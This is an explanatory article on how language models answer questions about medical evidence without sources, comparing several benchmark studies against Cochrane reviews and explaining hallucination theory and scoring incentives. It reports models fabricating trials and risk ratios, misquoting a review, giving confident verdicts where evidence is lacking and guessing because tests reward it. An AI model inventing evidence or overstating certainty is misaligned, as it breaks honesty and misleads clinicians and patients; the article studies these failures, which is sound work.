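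People can also use a number in calculations. If half of the untreated children develop cerebral palsy or developmental delay, a risk ratio of 0.58 means 21 fewer affected children per 100. A researcher planning a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would enrol about 80 babies in each group. If the true ratio were 0.85, the trial would need nearly 700 in each group, so a trial with 80 would probably miss a real benefit. An ethics committee that believed the 0.58 figure might object to any trial that gives some babies a placebo, as the largest one under way does.

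The interval adds to the problem because it looks like an honest statement of uncertainty. Readers know that a range of 0.40 to 0.85 allows for error, and may assume that it covers all the uncertainty. Cochrane's *Stem cell-based therapies for brain injury in newborns born preterm*, a summary for the public, tells parents that the reviewers could not include any studies, which no interval can express.

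One advantage of a precise claim over a vague one is that readers can show it is wrong. Anyone who opens the Cochrane review will see at once that the 16 trials are fictitious. Without such a review, readers have no titles to look up, because ChatGPT did not name any of its trials, and a reader whose own search finds nothing may suspect that the search missed them.

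## Does the treatment work? Verdicts from memory on thousands of Cochrane questions

Researchers need thousands of cases to measure how often closed-book conclusions are wrong, but checking that many abstracts as closely as the one on stem cells would take years. Several teams have therefore asked models only for a verdict of yes, no or not enough evidence on questions such as "Can listening to music improve sleep in adults with insomnia?" A program can then compare the answers with Cochrane's.

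Some earlier tests allowed only yes or no as answers. *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 100 treatments, including apple cider vinegar for ear infections, using questions from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, a public test set for search systems. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) used 150 questions from the same track. Seven language models answered about 80% correctly, compared with 50% to 70% for search engines, though the models' scores depended on the wording of the prompt. Cochrane reviewers often can't say yes or no, and models score lower on tests that include such cases.

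### Six models on 2,786 questions

For *MedREQAL*, Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2024) collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2018 to 2023. They had GPT-3.5 turn each review's objective into a question and its Authors' Conclusions into a label: "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". GPT-3.5 labelled a review of music for insomnia "supported" because it concluded that music "may be effective". It labelled a review of alpha-lipoic acid for nerve damage in diabetes "refuted" because it concluded that the supplement probably has little or no effect on symptoms. "Refuted" therefore usually means that a treatment makes no difference, rather than that it does harm.

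The team asked six pre-2025 models the 2,786 questions without giving them any papers. GPT-4 (the Turbo version of January 2024), Mistral 7B and Mixtral are general-purpose models, while ChatDoctor, MedAlpaca and PMC-LLaMa had further training on medical text. The table shows how many times each model chose each answer, and its last column is explained below.

| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling |
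|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 753 | 3 | 2,030 | 62.0% | 59% |
| MedAlpaca | 1,010 | 43 | 1,733 | 55.2% | 53% |
| Mistral | 1,277 | 30 | 1,404 | 50.8% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 1,835 | 5 | 946 | 41.3% | 38% |
| PMC-LLaMa | 1,417 | 682 | 687 | 32.4% | 30% |
| ChatDoctor | 2,046 | 200 | 103 | 22.1% | 18% |
| *Labels* | *543* | *186* | *2,057* | | |

(The rows for Mistral and ChatDoctor fall 75 and 437 short of the total, presumably because some answers contained no readable label.)

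GPT-4 answered "supported" 1,835 times, but only 543 questions had that label, so at least 1,292 of those answers, or 70%, were wrong by this standard. It also gave a definite verdict on at least 1,111 of the 2,057 questions labelled "not enough information".

One of these questions was whether interventions to improve appropriate polypharmacy lead to clinically significant improvement. Polypharmacy means taking several medicines at once, and the Cochrane review looked at ways to ensure that older people take the right ones. The reviewers concluded that it was unclear whether these interventions made a clinically significant difference. GPT-4 answered that they "have been shown to result in clinically significant improvements in various studies". It listed better adherence, fewer adverse drug events and better outcomes for patients, but named none of the studies. Mixtral wrote that some studies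 had found improvements and others had not, and chose "not enough information".

The question is poor because it lacks most of the four PICO parts. It leaves out that the patients were older people, what the treatment was compared with and which outcome should improve. But GPT-4 could have pointed this out, and its answer still contradicts the review.

The models almost never answered "refuted". GPT-4 did so five times and Mixtral three times, although 186 questions had this label. Vladika and colleagues suggest that the models confuse "refuted" (evidence of no effect) with "not enough information" (no evidence of an effect) because reviewers phrase both kinds of conclusion negatively.

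The team also compared the models' written explanations with the Authors' Conclusions, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. ChatDoctor got the highest score, 86.0, despite having the worst verdicts. The team thinks it picked up authentic medical phrasing from the doctor-patient conversations it was trained on. A text can therefore score well for similarity even when its answer is wrong.

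### Always giving the same answer

Always answering "not enough information" would have been correct on 2,057 of the 2,786 questions, or 74%. None of the six models reached that score. The more often a model gave this answer, the more accurate it was, from Mixtral, which gave it 2,030 times, to ChatDoctor, which gave it 103 times.

This raises the possibility that the accuracy figures reflect only the models' habits. One way to check is to keep a model's answers but shuffle them, so that they fall on the questions at random. For GPT-4, the expected share of correct answers is then

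(1,835 × 543 + 5 × 186 + 946 × 2,057) / 2,786² ≈ 0.38

GPT-4's real answers scored 41.3%, about three points better than its shuffled ones. The last column of the table gives this comparison for every model, and the real answers scored only two to five points higher than the shuffled ones. By this measure, Mixtral's 21-point lead over GPT-4 almost disappears, and the models' answers had little to do with which question they were answering.

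Accuracy is a harsh measure when one answer is so common, so the team also reported a macro-averaged F1. For each of the three answers, precision is how often the model was right when it gave that answer, and recall is how often it gave that answer when it was the correct one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and the macro average weights the three answers equally. A program that always answers "not enough information" gets an F1 of 85% on that answer and zero on the other two, for an average of 28.3%. GPT-4 also scored 28.3%, and the best model, Mixtral, scored 34.8%.

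### GPT-5 and the questions without an answer

Wang and Chen (2025) ran a larger test on newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*. They had GPT-4o write a question and an answer for each of 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2010 to 2025. They then put the questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small, fast model, and to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 67.8% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini on 60.3%.

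In this test the commonest answer was "yes", with 61% of the labels. Always answering "yes" would have done about as well as GPT-4o-mini and seven points worse than GPT-5. But both models knew more than this comparison suggests. If their answers had been shuffled, GPT-4o-mini would have scored about 48% and GPT-5 about 43%, so the real answers were 12 and 25 points better. (These figures are approximate because they come from the rounded results below.)

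| Label | Questions | GPT-5 precision | GPT-5 recall | GPT-5 F1 | GPT-4o-mini precision | GPT-4o-mini recall | GPT-4o-mini F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| No | 2,309 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

All of GPT-5's advantage came from questions where the answer was not "yes". It correctly identified 65% of the "no" questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4o-mini, and more than twice as many of the "no evidence" questions. Its recall on the "yes" questions was slightly lower.

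GPT-5 gave a definite verdict on 63% of the questions labelled "no evidence", and Wang and Chen conclude that it tends to give confident answers and expresses uncertainty too rarely. However, its precision and recall imply that it answered "no evidence" about 1,300 times, which is more than the number of questions with that label. About 900 of these answers were for questions labelled "yes" or "no". Usually answering "no evidence" to the wrong questions is a different fault from GPT-4's in MedREQAL, and telling a model to be more cautious would probably not fix it.

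GPT-4o-mini made one of its more consequential mistakes on antiplatelet drugs, which make blood less likely to clot. Asked whether they reduce deaths from any cause in people with intermittent claudication, which is leg pain during walking caused by narrowed arteries, it answered "no" and explained that current evidence suggests the drugs "do not significantly reduce" such deaths. The Cochrane review reported a risk ratio of 0.76 with an interval of 0.60 to 0.98, so patients who took the drugs had about a quarter less risk of dying.

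This claim is contradicted but believable. The interval only just excludes 1, and small trials of the same drugs could easily have found no significant difference in deaths. A model trained on reports of such trials might well answer as GPT-4o-mini did if it could not reproduce the pooled result. One of the main reasons for doing a systematic review is to combine trials that are too small to settle the question on their own.

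The results also varied by medical field. GPT-4o-mini's scores ranged from 43.4% in wound care to 72.7% in rheumatology, and GPT-5's from 52.1% in health and safety at work to 74.6% in tobacco, drugs and alcohol. Some of this variation is noise, since the workplace category had only 48 reviews. In neonatal care, which had 400, GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5% and GPT-5 68.8%, a much larger gap than the overall one. Scores were also higher for frequently cited reviews.

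Wang and Chen also wrote questions from clinical guidelines. GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether evidence supported American Heart Association recommendations 94.0% of the time. It got only 56.3% on questions drawn from guidelines written as ordinary prose, and 31.6% on those where the answer was "no". One of these was whether dry needling, which resembles acupuncture, adds any benefit to physical therapy for chronic neck pain. The answer in the guideline was no, but GPT-4o-mini answered yes.

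### How far to trust a "yes"

A clinician with a single answer from GPT-5 needs to know its precision. In this test, a "yes" was correct 84% of the time, a "no" 58% of the time and "no evidence" 30% of the time. But precision depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. GPT-5 answered "yes" to 76% of the questions labelled "yes" and to about 22% of the others. Suppose it kept those rates on a set like MedREQAL, where only 19.5% of the labels are positive:

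precision = (0.76 × 0.195) / (0.76 × 0.195 + 0.22 × 0.805) ≈ 0.46

More than half of its positive answers would then be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the rates would probably change too. Still, someone who asks mostly about unproven treatments should expect a "yes" to be less reliable than the 84% suggests.

### Why the two tests disagree about Cochrane

The rise from GPT-4's 41.3% to GPT-5's 67.8% can't be read as progress between early 2024 and August 2025, because the two tests have very different answer keys. "Not enough information" makes up 74% of the labels in MedREQAL, while "no evidence" makes up 12% in Wang and Chen's dataset. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a third dataset, MedRevQA, from 16,501 Cochrane abstracts, and its share of such labels is between those two.

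| Dataset | Reviews from | Labels written by | Yes | No | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedREQAL | 2018–2023 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 7% | 74% |
| MedRevQA | 2000–January 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Wang and Chen | 2010–2025 | GPT-4o | 61% | 27% | 12% |

The different publication years can't explain the gap between MedREQAL and Wang and Chen's dataset. MedREQAL has 2,057 inconclusive reviews from six years, while Wang and Chen's dataset has 1,054 from a 16-year period that includes those six. If Wang and Chen's dataset contains all the MedREQAL reviews, at least 1,003 of them changed from "not enough information" to "yes" or "no".

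One cause is the labelling model. MedREQAL and MedRevQA used almost the same instructions, but GPT-3.5 called 74% of its reviews inconclusive and GPT-4o-mini only 42%. The older reviews in MedRevQA may account for part of that difference. Both sets of instructions reserved "not enough information" for cases where the reviewers had reached no verdict, and otherwise required "supported" or "refuted", even if the certainty was low.

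GPT-3.5 may not have followed the instruction to disregard the quality of the evidence. MedREQAL defends the 74% by citing Howick and colleagues, who examined 2,428 Cochrane reviews and found that only 26% of the treatments had effects supported by evidence of at least moderate quality. The remaining 74% matches MedREQAL's figure, but Howick and colleagues were measuring evidence quality. If the match is more than a coincidence, it suggests that GPT-3.5 treated many low-certainty findings as no finding at all.

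The questions differ as well. For MedREQAL, GPT-3.5 had to write a short, general question based on the review's objective, and it produced vague ones like the polypharmacy question. Wang and Chen's examples are more specific, such as whether adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy improves five-year survival in women with cervical cancer. The abstract reports an improvement of 6%, and questions about results in the abstract will usually have an answer. The name of the third option matters too. Wang and Chen's models could choose "No Evidence", but a model that recalled a few weak trials might reasonably have avoided that option because it literally means there is none.

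These choices can determine whether a model's answer is marked correct. The invented review of drug A found, with low certainty and a wide interval, that the drug "may reduce deaths". Under the MedREQAL instructions, the correct label is "supported", so a model that answered "not enough information" would be marked wrong, even though many statisticians would agree with that answer.

GPT-4's apparent bias towards "yes" also depends on the answer key. It chose "supported" for 66% of the MedREQAL questions, which is more than three times the share in the MedREQAL labels but close to the 61% in Wang and Chen's labels. The polypharmacy answer is wrong under either set of labels, because the reviewers called the effect unclear.

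### Did anyone check the labels?

Each team checked 100 items by hand. Two MedREQAL authors found 94% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. The most common labelling error was marking a "refuted" verdict based on weak evidence as "not enough information". For MedRevQA, a physician and one author found 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. Many of the errors were again mix-ups between these two labels. Wang and Chen found that all 100 questions were relevant, 86% of the items were fully consistent with the review, and another 6% were partly correct.

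These results show that wrong labels don't explain most of the models' low scores. If 8% to 14% of Wang and Chen's labels are wrong, a model that always answered correctly would still score around 86% to 92%, well above GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini matched 91.6% of the labels when given the right abstract.

The checks are much less informative about the individual verdicts. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 12 of Wang and Chen's "no evidence" items and about seven of MedREQAL's "refuted" ones. If the labelling errors are concentrated in these categories, they partly explain GPT-5's F1 of 0.33 on "no evidence". Labelling errors alone don't explain why the two datasets disagree. At the error rates found in the checks, they would affect at most about 600 of the 2,786 MedREQAL reviews, but the datasets differ on at least 1,003 if both contain the same reviews. In many of the remaining disagreements,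 both labels must have looked acceptable to a human reader, each as the answer to its own dataset's question.

### Later tests

Average recall is a fairer way to compare tests with different answer keys. It gives the three verdicts equal weight, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 33.3% on any of these tests. In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-4o-mini's average recall was 45% and GPT-5's was 59%.

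In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika and colleagues tested eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025, again without source papers. Average recall on MedRevQA ranged from 37.6% for PMC-LLaMa to 46.3% for Mistral 24B, with GPT-4o at 45.1% and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at 46.2%. These scores are close to GPT-4o-mini's in the other test, so GPT-5's 59% probably reflects some progress, though testing both generations of models on the same questions would give a better comparison.

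The team also selected 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict in a later version of the review. Its two annotators checked and corrected all the labels by hand, so mistakes by the labelling model can't explain the results. Measured against the latest verdicts, average recall was between 30.8% and 39.3%, hardly better than always giving the same answer. The models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions. In an example from the MedREQAL test, on whether sugar solution relieves pain when newborn babies have blood taken from the heel, Mixtral answered "not enough information" and cited a 2016 Cochrane review. By 2023, the reviewers had concluded that the solution probably reduces the pain.

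Inconclusive questions are also hard for models when people write the labels. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models against labels written by annotators. The models did worst where the effect was uncertain, even when they were given the studies.

There appears to be no verdict test of this size on models released in 2026, and GPT-5 is the newest model with published results for each answer. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 203 questions from Cochrane reviews. It left out questions without a clear answer, so it can't show how well the models recognise missing evidence. Without any studies to read, the models expressed uncertainty less often when they wrote freely than when "uncertain" was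 one of four options.

All the large tests described here offered the model "not enough evidence" as an option, which people rarely do when they type a question into a chatbot. Chatbot users may therefore get a definite answer even more often than these scores indicate. In some of the free-form answers that Mo and colleagues examined, the models gave a definite verdict and a plausible explanation even though the researchers had replaced the real treatment with a toxic substance.

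## Why models do better on well-known evidence and guess on the rest

GPT-5 was more accurate on Cochrane reviews that had been cited more often. When Wang and Chen grouped the reviews in their test by number of citations, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59.1% in the least-cited group to 79.1% in the most-cited. GPT-4o-mini also got about half its verdicts right on reviews cited fewer than 10 times and almost four fifths right on those cited over 100 times.

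GPT-5 got about one verdict in five wrong even on the best-known reviews. On the least-cited ones, it may have done no better than a program that always answers "yes". That program would have been right 61% of the time across the whole dataset, though the share of "yes" answers could be different among little-cited reviews.

### How large the citation effect is

Wang and Chen measured the effect with a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). An accuracy of 59.1% corresponds to odds of 0.591/0.409 ≈ 1.44, and 79.1% corresponds to odds of about 3.78, which are 2.6 times as high. For GPT-5, they report an odds ratio of 1.34 (95% interval 1.29 to 1.40) for each one-unit increase in log(1 + citations). They added 1 because some reviews have no citations and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

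According to their abstract, each doubling of citations raises the odds by roughly 30%. That would be about right if they had used logarithms to base 2. They do not state the base, but most statistical software uses the natural logarithm by default, and then a doubling adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.693 units:

1.34^0.693 ≈ 1.22

This is an increase of 22%. The natural logarithm also fits the grouped results better. If a typical review has 4 citations in the lowest group and 200 in the highest, the regression would predict a roughly threefold rise in the odds with natural logarithms and a nearly fivefold rise with base 2, compared with the 2.6-fold rise between the groups. In practice the difference is small. If GPT-5 has a 60% chance of being right about one review, its chance for a review with twice as many citations is about 65% with natural logarithms and 66% with base 2.

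### Is it fame, age or a clearer answer?

Older reviews have had more time to collect citations, so age might explain the pattern. Wang and Chen aimed to control for publication year, but they report only separate breakdowns by citations and by year. Accuracy did not rise steadily with age. It stayed between 55% and 65% for reviews from 2010 to 2015 and dipped slightly for reviews from 2025. They conclude that prominence matters rather than age. A regression with both variables would have been a stronger test, especially since another dataset shows a trend with age. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika and colleagues found that the average F1 of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year.

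Clear answers may explain part of GPT-5's higher score on the most-cited reviews, but not all of it. Researchers may cite a review more often when it has a clear answer, and clear answers are easier to guess. GPT-5 was right on 76% of the questions labelled "yes" but only 37% of those labelled "no evidence", so a group with more "yes" questions would get a higher score. But even if every question in the most-cited group had been a "yes", GPT-5 would have scored 76% at its usual rate, which is below the 79.1% it scored.

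But a treatment with a large, consistent effect may both attract more citations and be easier to judge from general medical knowledge. GPT-4o-mini's errors on American Heart Association guidelines fit this explanation. Of these errors, 81 concerned recommendations based on limited data and 20 concerned expert opinion, while only three concerned recommendations with the strongest trial evidence. Separating the two explanations would require comparing reviews with similar effect sizes and certainty but different numbers of citations, which Wang and Chen did not do.

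Citations probably matter partly because each citing paper repeats the result, and guidelines, textbooks and news stories repeat it too. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot count the repetitions for GPT-5. Vladika and colleagues could count them for OLMo 2, whose training text is public. The name of Cochrane's journal appears 144,493 times in that text, and the titles of older reviews generally appear more often than those of newer ones.

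A model may not retain a review that was in its training text. Vladika and colleagues are almost certain that OLMo 2's training data included the Cochrane reviews, but the model's average recall on their verdict questions was 42.5%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Two models with extra training on PubMed, which contains all the abstracts behind the questions, did slightly worse. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may retain more from a single exposure to a text.

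### A floor under the error rate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of how models handle rarely repeated facts. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't memorised.

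Their result builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised. Suppose someone reads 1,000 sentences, each giving the result of one trial, and 200 of them are about trials that come up only once. Turing's estimate is that the next sentence has about a 20% chance of describing a trial that is new to the reader. A model could in principle memorise every fact it saw once, but the share of such facts still matters because it indicates how many others the model never saw.

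Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, a model trained only to imitate text satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's own answers and those in the training text fall among the answers to which the model assigns high probability. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

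As an invented example, suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of risk ratios, and 20% of them concern a comparison that appears only once. If every risk ratio lies between 0.30 and 1.70, to two decimals, each question has 140 wrong answers. The floor is then

0.20 − 2/140 − (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000 − δ ≈ 0.17 − δ

A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) would therefore give a wrong risk ratio at least 17% of the time. It could avoid this by answering "I don't know" about every comparison it had not seen, but δ would then be large because the model would no longer be imitating its training text. Papers and textbooks contain far more results than statements that a result is unknown.

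The bound is useful only with a lot of data and many possible answers. With 10,000 statements instead of 100 million, the third term alone would be about 0.90, and the floor would fall below zero. The floor also falls below zero for verdict questions, which have only one or two wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. With three options and no way to tell true answers from false ones, it gives a minimum error rate of two thirds, the same as random guessing.

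### How far medical results are arbitrary

The bound unrealistically assumes that the training text has no errors, that there is only one way to state each fact, and that users ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing these assumptions would probably produce more errors. The bound also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which is often false in medicine.

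Drugs of the same class often have similar effects, and most treatments change the risk of death only modestly. In Koyun's experiment with trial results, Claude Sonnet 5 made fairly good estimates even after he removed the name of the treatment. A model that has never seen a trial of a new blood pressure drug can reasonably predict that the drug lowers blood pressure, but not that the risk ratio for stroke was 0.83 rather than 0.78.

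A famous trial's main result may appear in thousands of documents, so a model has many chances to learn it. The risk ratio from a trial of 60 patients may appear only in the trial's abstract and one table of a systematic review. Models should therefore state famous results correctly, often get the direction right for the others, and guess their exact numbers. This is an inference from the theory of Kalai and colleagues, whose work did not test medical facts. It would explain why ChatGPT could write believable figures about stem cells for premature babies, even though no trials on that question had been completed. Similarly, models invent more references for less familiar disorders.

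Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also distinguish one-off details, where errors are unavoidable, from recurring patterns such as grammar. A systematic review's phrasing and structure recur in thousands of other reviews, but its pooled result may be unique.

### Why later training may not stop the guessing

The floor applies only to the model that comes out of pretraining. Developers could then train it to indicate when it lacks an answer, and Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. Their example is a program that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

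Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the way developers score models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

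They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each error. Guessing then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. (The paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.)

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about risk ratios, one per trial. Sixty of the questions are about famous trials whose results both models have learned, and each model answers 57 of these correctly. On the other 40, one model guesses and gets two right, while the other abstains.

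| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with three points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 59 | 41 | 0 | 59 | −64 |
| Abstains on the obscure trials | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

The model with 41 errors does slightly better on the usual score than the model with three, but a doctor who wanted to use the numbers would prefer the model with three.

The argument about incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of scoring rules, not by training models under different rules and comparing the results. Developers may also use penalties in training that do not appear in public tests.

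The medical verdict tests have the same problem, even though they offered "not enough evidence" as an option. That verdict describes the state of the research, not whether the model has the information to answer. In Wang and Chen's test, any answer outside the permitted list counted as an error, so a model that had not been trained on a review would lose the point for answering "I don't know". Choosing "no evidence" instead could also be marked wrong if, say, 20 good trials had settled the question. In the instructions that Vladika and colleagues gave the models, the option likewise referred to insufficient evidence.

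### When the remembered answer is out of date

Repetition helps a model memorise a conclusion whether or not it is still correct. One example is the use of probiotics to prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature babies. In 2014, Cochrane's reviewers wrote that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". By 2023, they rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and wanted further large, high-quality trials before anyone used the results to set policy. Mistral 24B, released in January 2025, still answered that probiotics can reduce the risk, and cited the 2014 review.

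Mixtral misreported the evidence on sugar solution for pain in newborn babies. It quoted the 2016 Cochrane review *Sucrose for analgesia in newborn infants undergoing painful procedures* as finding "considerable uncertainty" about sucrose, but the review concluded that sucrose is effective for single painful events such as a heel lance, the small cut used for taking blood. The sentence Mixtral quoted does not appear in the review's abstract. Vladika and colleagues present this in MedREQAL as another case of outdated knowledge, but it is a different kind of error.

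The later review, Cochrane's *Sucrose for analgesia (pain relief) in newborn infants undergoing heel lance*, did not overturn that conclusion. The pain score 30 seconds after the heel lance was 1.70 points lower with sucrose in the 2016 review and 1.74 points lower in the update, according to the overview *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*. The certainty of the evidence fell from high to moderate. Mixtral may have confused heel lances with other procedures, such as eye examinations, for which the 2016 review did find the evidence inconclusive. Newer training data would not necessarily have prevented this mistake.

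The eight models in *Facts Fade Fast* showed only a weak preference for outdated verdicts. On the 512 questions where Cochrane had changed its answer, individual models gave the old verdict 32% to 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three verdicts. Averaged over the eight models, recall was 37.6% against the old verdicts and 35.1% against the new ones. Six models had a higher F1 when graded against the old verdicts, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 had a higher F1 against the new ones.

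Some answers matched neither version of the Cochrane review. In 2006, Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether people with sickle cell disease in malarial areas should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria. In 2019, it clearly concluded that they should. GPT-4o and Mistral agreed with the 2019 conclusion, but Llama 3.3 wrote that routine use is not recommended. The models may never have reliably learned either conclusion for many of the 512 questions.

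A citation at least lets the reader see how old the evidence is. Mistral mentioned Cochrane in 783 of its 16,501 answers on the full dataset, but GPT-4o did so in only two. GPT-4o usually referred to unnamed "studies", which give the reader no date to check.

Newer models can fail to incorporate a change in guidance fully even when the prompt includes the new text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old and new versions of guideline recommendations, 1,709 in all. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it fully in only 77.9%, though 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct. The prompt also included the old recommendation, so the results do not show how often the model would have recalled it from training.

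### Do newer models abstain more?

Newer training may already reward models for admitting ignorance, in which case the problem would be smaller in newer models than the results for GPT-5 and earlier models suggest. Claude Opus 4.7's results give some support to this, since it abstained on most of the papers in the social science test. But it still didn't abstain often enough, because none of the effect sizes it gave was close to the published one.

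The most direct medical test from 2026, *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues), is less encouraging, though it covers older models such as GPT-4.1. It used multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and a commercial question bank, each in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed, and one with both changes. A cautious model should become much less certain when key details are removed, since the question may no longer have a clear answer.

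To measure uncertainty, Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction to find, for each question, a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. For most models, adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing the details did. Part of this increase may be due simply to the sets having one more option to include. GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions, as its uncertainty did not always rise when it could abstain.

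Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they should have. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and neither worked examples nor instructions to reason step by step made much difference. The team could not include OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI does not release the probabilities that the method needs.

Exam questions also differ from questions about evidence because they have known answers that a well-trained doctor could give, while a question about a little-studied treatment may have no answer yet. A model could learn to abstain on an exam question with missing details and still invent a risk ratio for an obscure trial. It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 abstain more when asked about medical evidence without being given any papers.

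## How certain models say the evidence is

When a model answers a question it should abstain from, its answer could still include a warning about how strong the evidence is. A clinician who sees "low-certainty evidence" after a risk ratio knows not to rely too heavily on that ratio. Cochrane's reviewers work out this rating from the trials they have collected, but a closed-book model has to recall it or guess it from the topic.

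### Rating Cochrane reviews from memory

For each verdict question, Wang and Chen also asked the model to rate the quality of the evidence as high, moderate, low, very low or missing. GPT-5 matched the answer key 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. Picking one of the five levels at random would score 20%. Always picking the most common level would score higher, but Wang and Chen do not report how common each level was, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 did better than that.

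The answer key also makes the task harder. GPT-4o read each abstract and gave the whole review a single label, although Cochrane's reviewers rate each outcome separately. A review can have moderate-certainty evidence about pain and very low-certainty evidence about deaths. "Missing" presumably meant only that the abstract gave no rating, so a model that correctly judged the evidence to be weak would lose the point.

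The models also had to predict whether the abstract reported a discrepancy between randomised trials and observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to patients without assigning treatments. For example, people who choose to take a supplement may be healthier to begin with, so an observational study can show a benefit that trials do not. GPT-5's F1 was 0.13 on reviews with a discrepancy, compared with 0.70 on those without one. Wang and Chen consider this part of the same weakness as its poor performance on "no evidence" questions. But many Cochrane reviews include only randomised trials, and a model given just the question could only guess whether the reviewers had compared the two kinds of study.

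The ratings looked much better on recommendations from American Heart Association guidelines. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's ratings (apparently from GPT-4o-mini) averaged 4.1 to 4.2 for recommendations with the best evidence, usually several randomised trials. They averaged about 3.9 for the middle level and 3.6 to 3.8 for recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion.

This time the model had the text of the recommendation, and guideline panels word their advice to match its strength. In one example, a heart scan "is reasonable" for certain patients with chest pain, which marks a recommendation of moderate strength. A model can pick up on such wording without any information about the trials. The scores also fell within a narrow range. Recommendations based on expert opinion scored only about half a point lower than the best-supported ones, so a reader would learn very little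 from a single score of 3.8.

### Looking for the grade inside the model

Models might contain information about the strength of evidence that their answers leave out. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) looked for this information in 22 open-weight models (models anyone can download), ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The study used 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources, and 20,611 of the claims had a grade on a four-level scale from high to very low.

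As a model processes a claim, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results to get a score for each grade, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(grade k) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Here h is the list of activations at the end of the claim. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constants b, not the language model. If the probe can predict the grades of new claims, the activations must contain some information related to the grade.

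Tayebi Arasteh scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the grade "low", this is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "low" claim a higher probability of being "low" than a randomly chosen claim with another grade. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe 100%. Averaged over the four grades, the median AUROC across the 22 models was 71.8%, and no model scored below 69.5%.

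When asked to state the grade in words, the models did no better than chance. The sixteen that gave usable answers had a median accuracy of 22.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing and about 47% for the probes. Showing the models eight graded examples did not help (21.8%). Their stated grades barely correlated with the assigned ones. The models seem to have favoured "moderate" without examples and "high" with them, although nearly three quarters of the test claims had one of the two lower grades.

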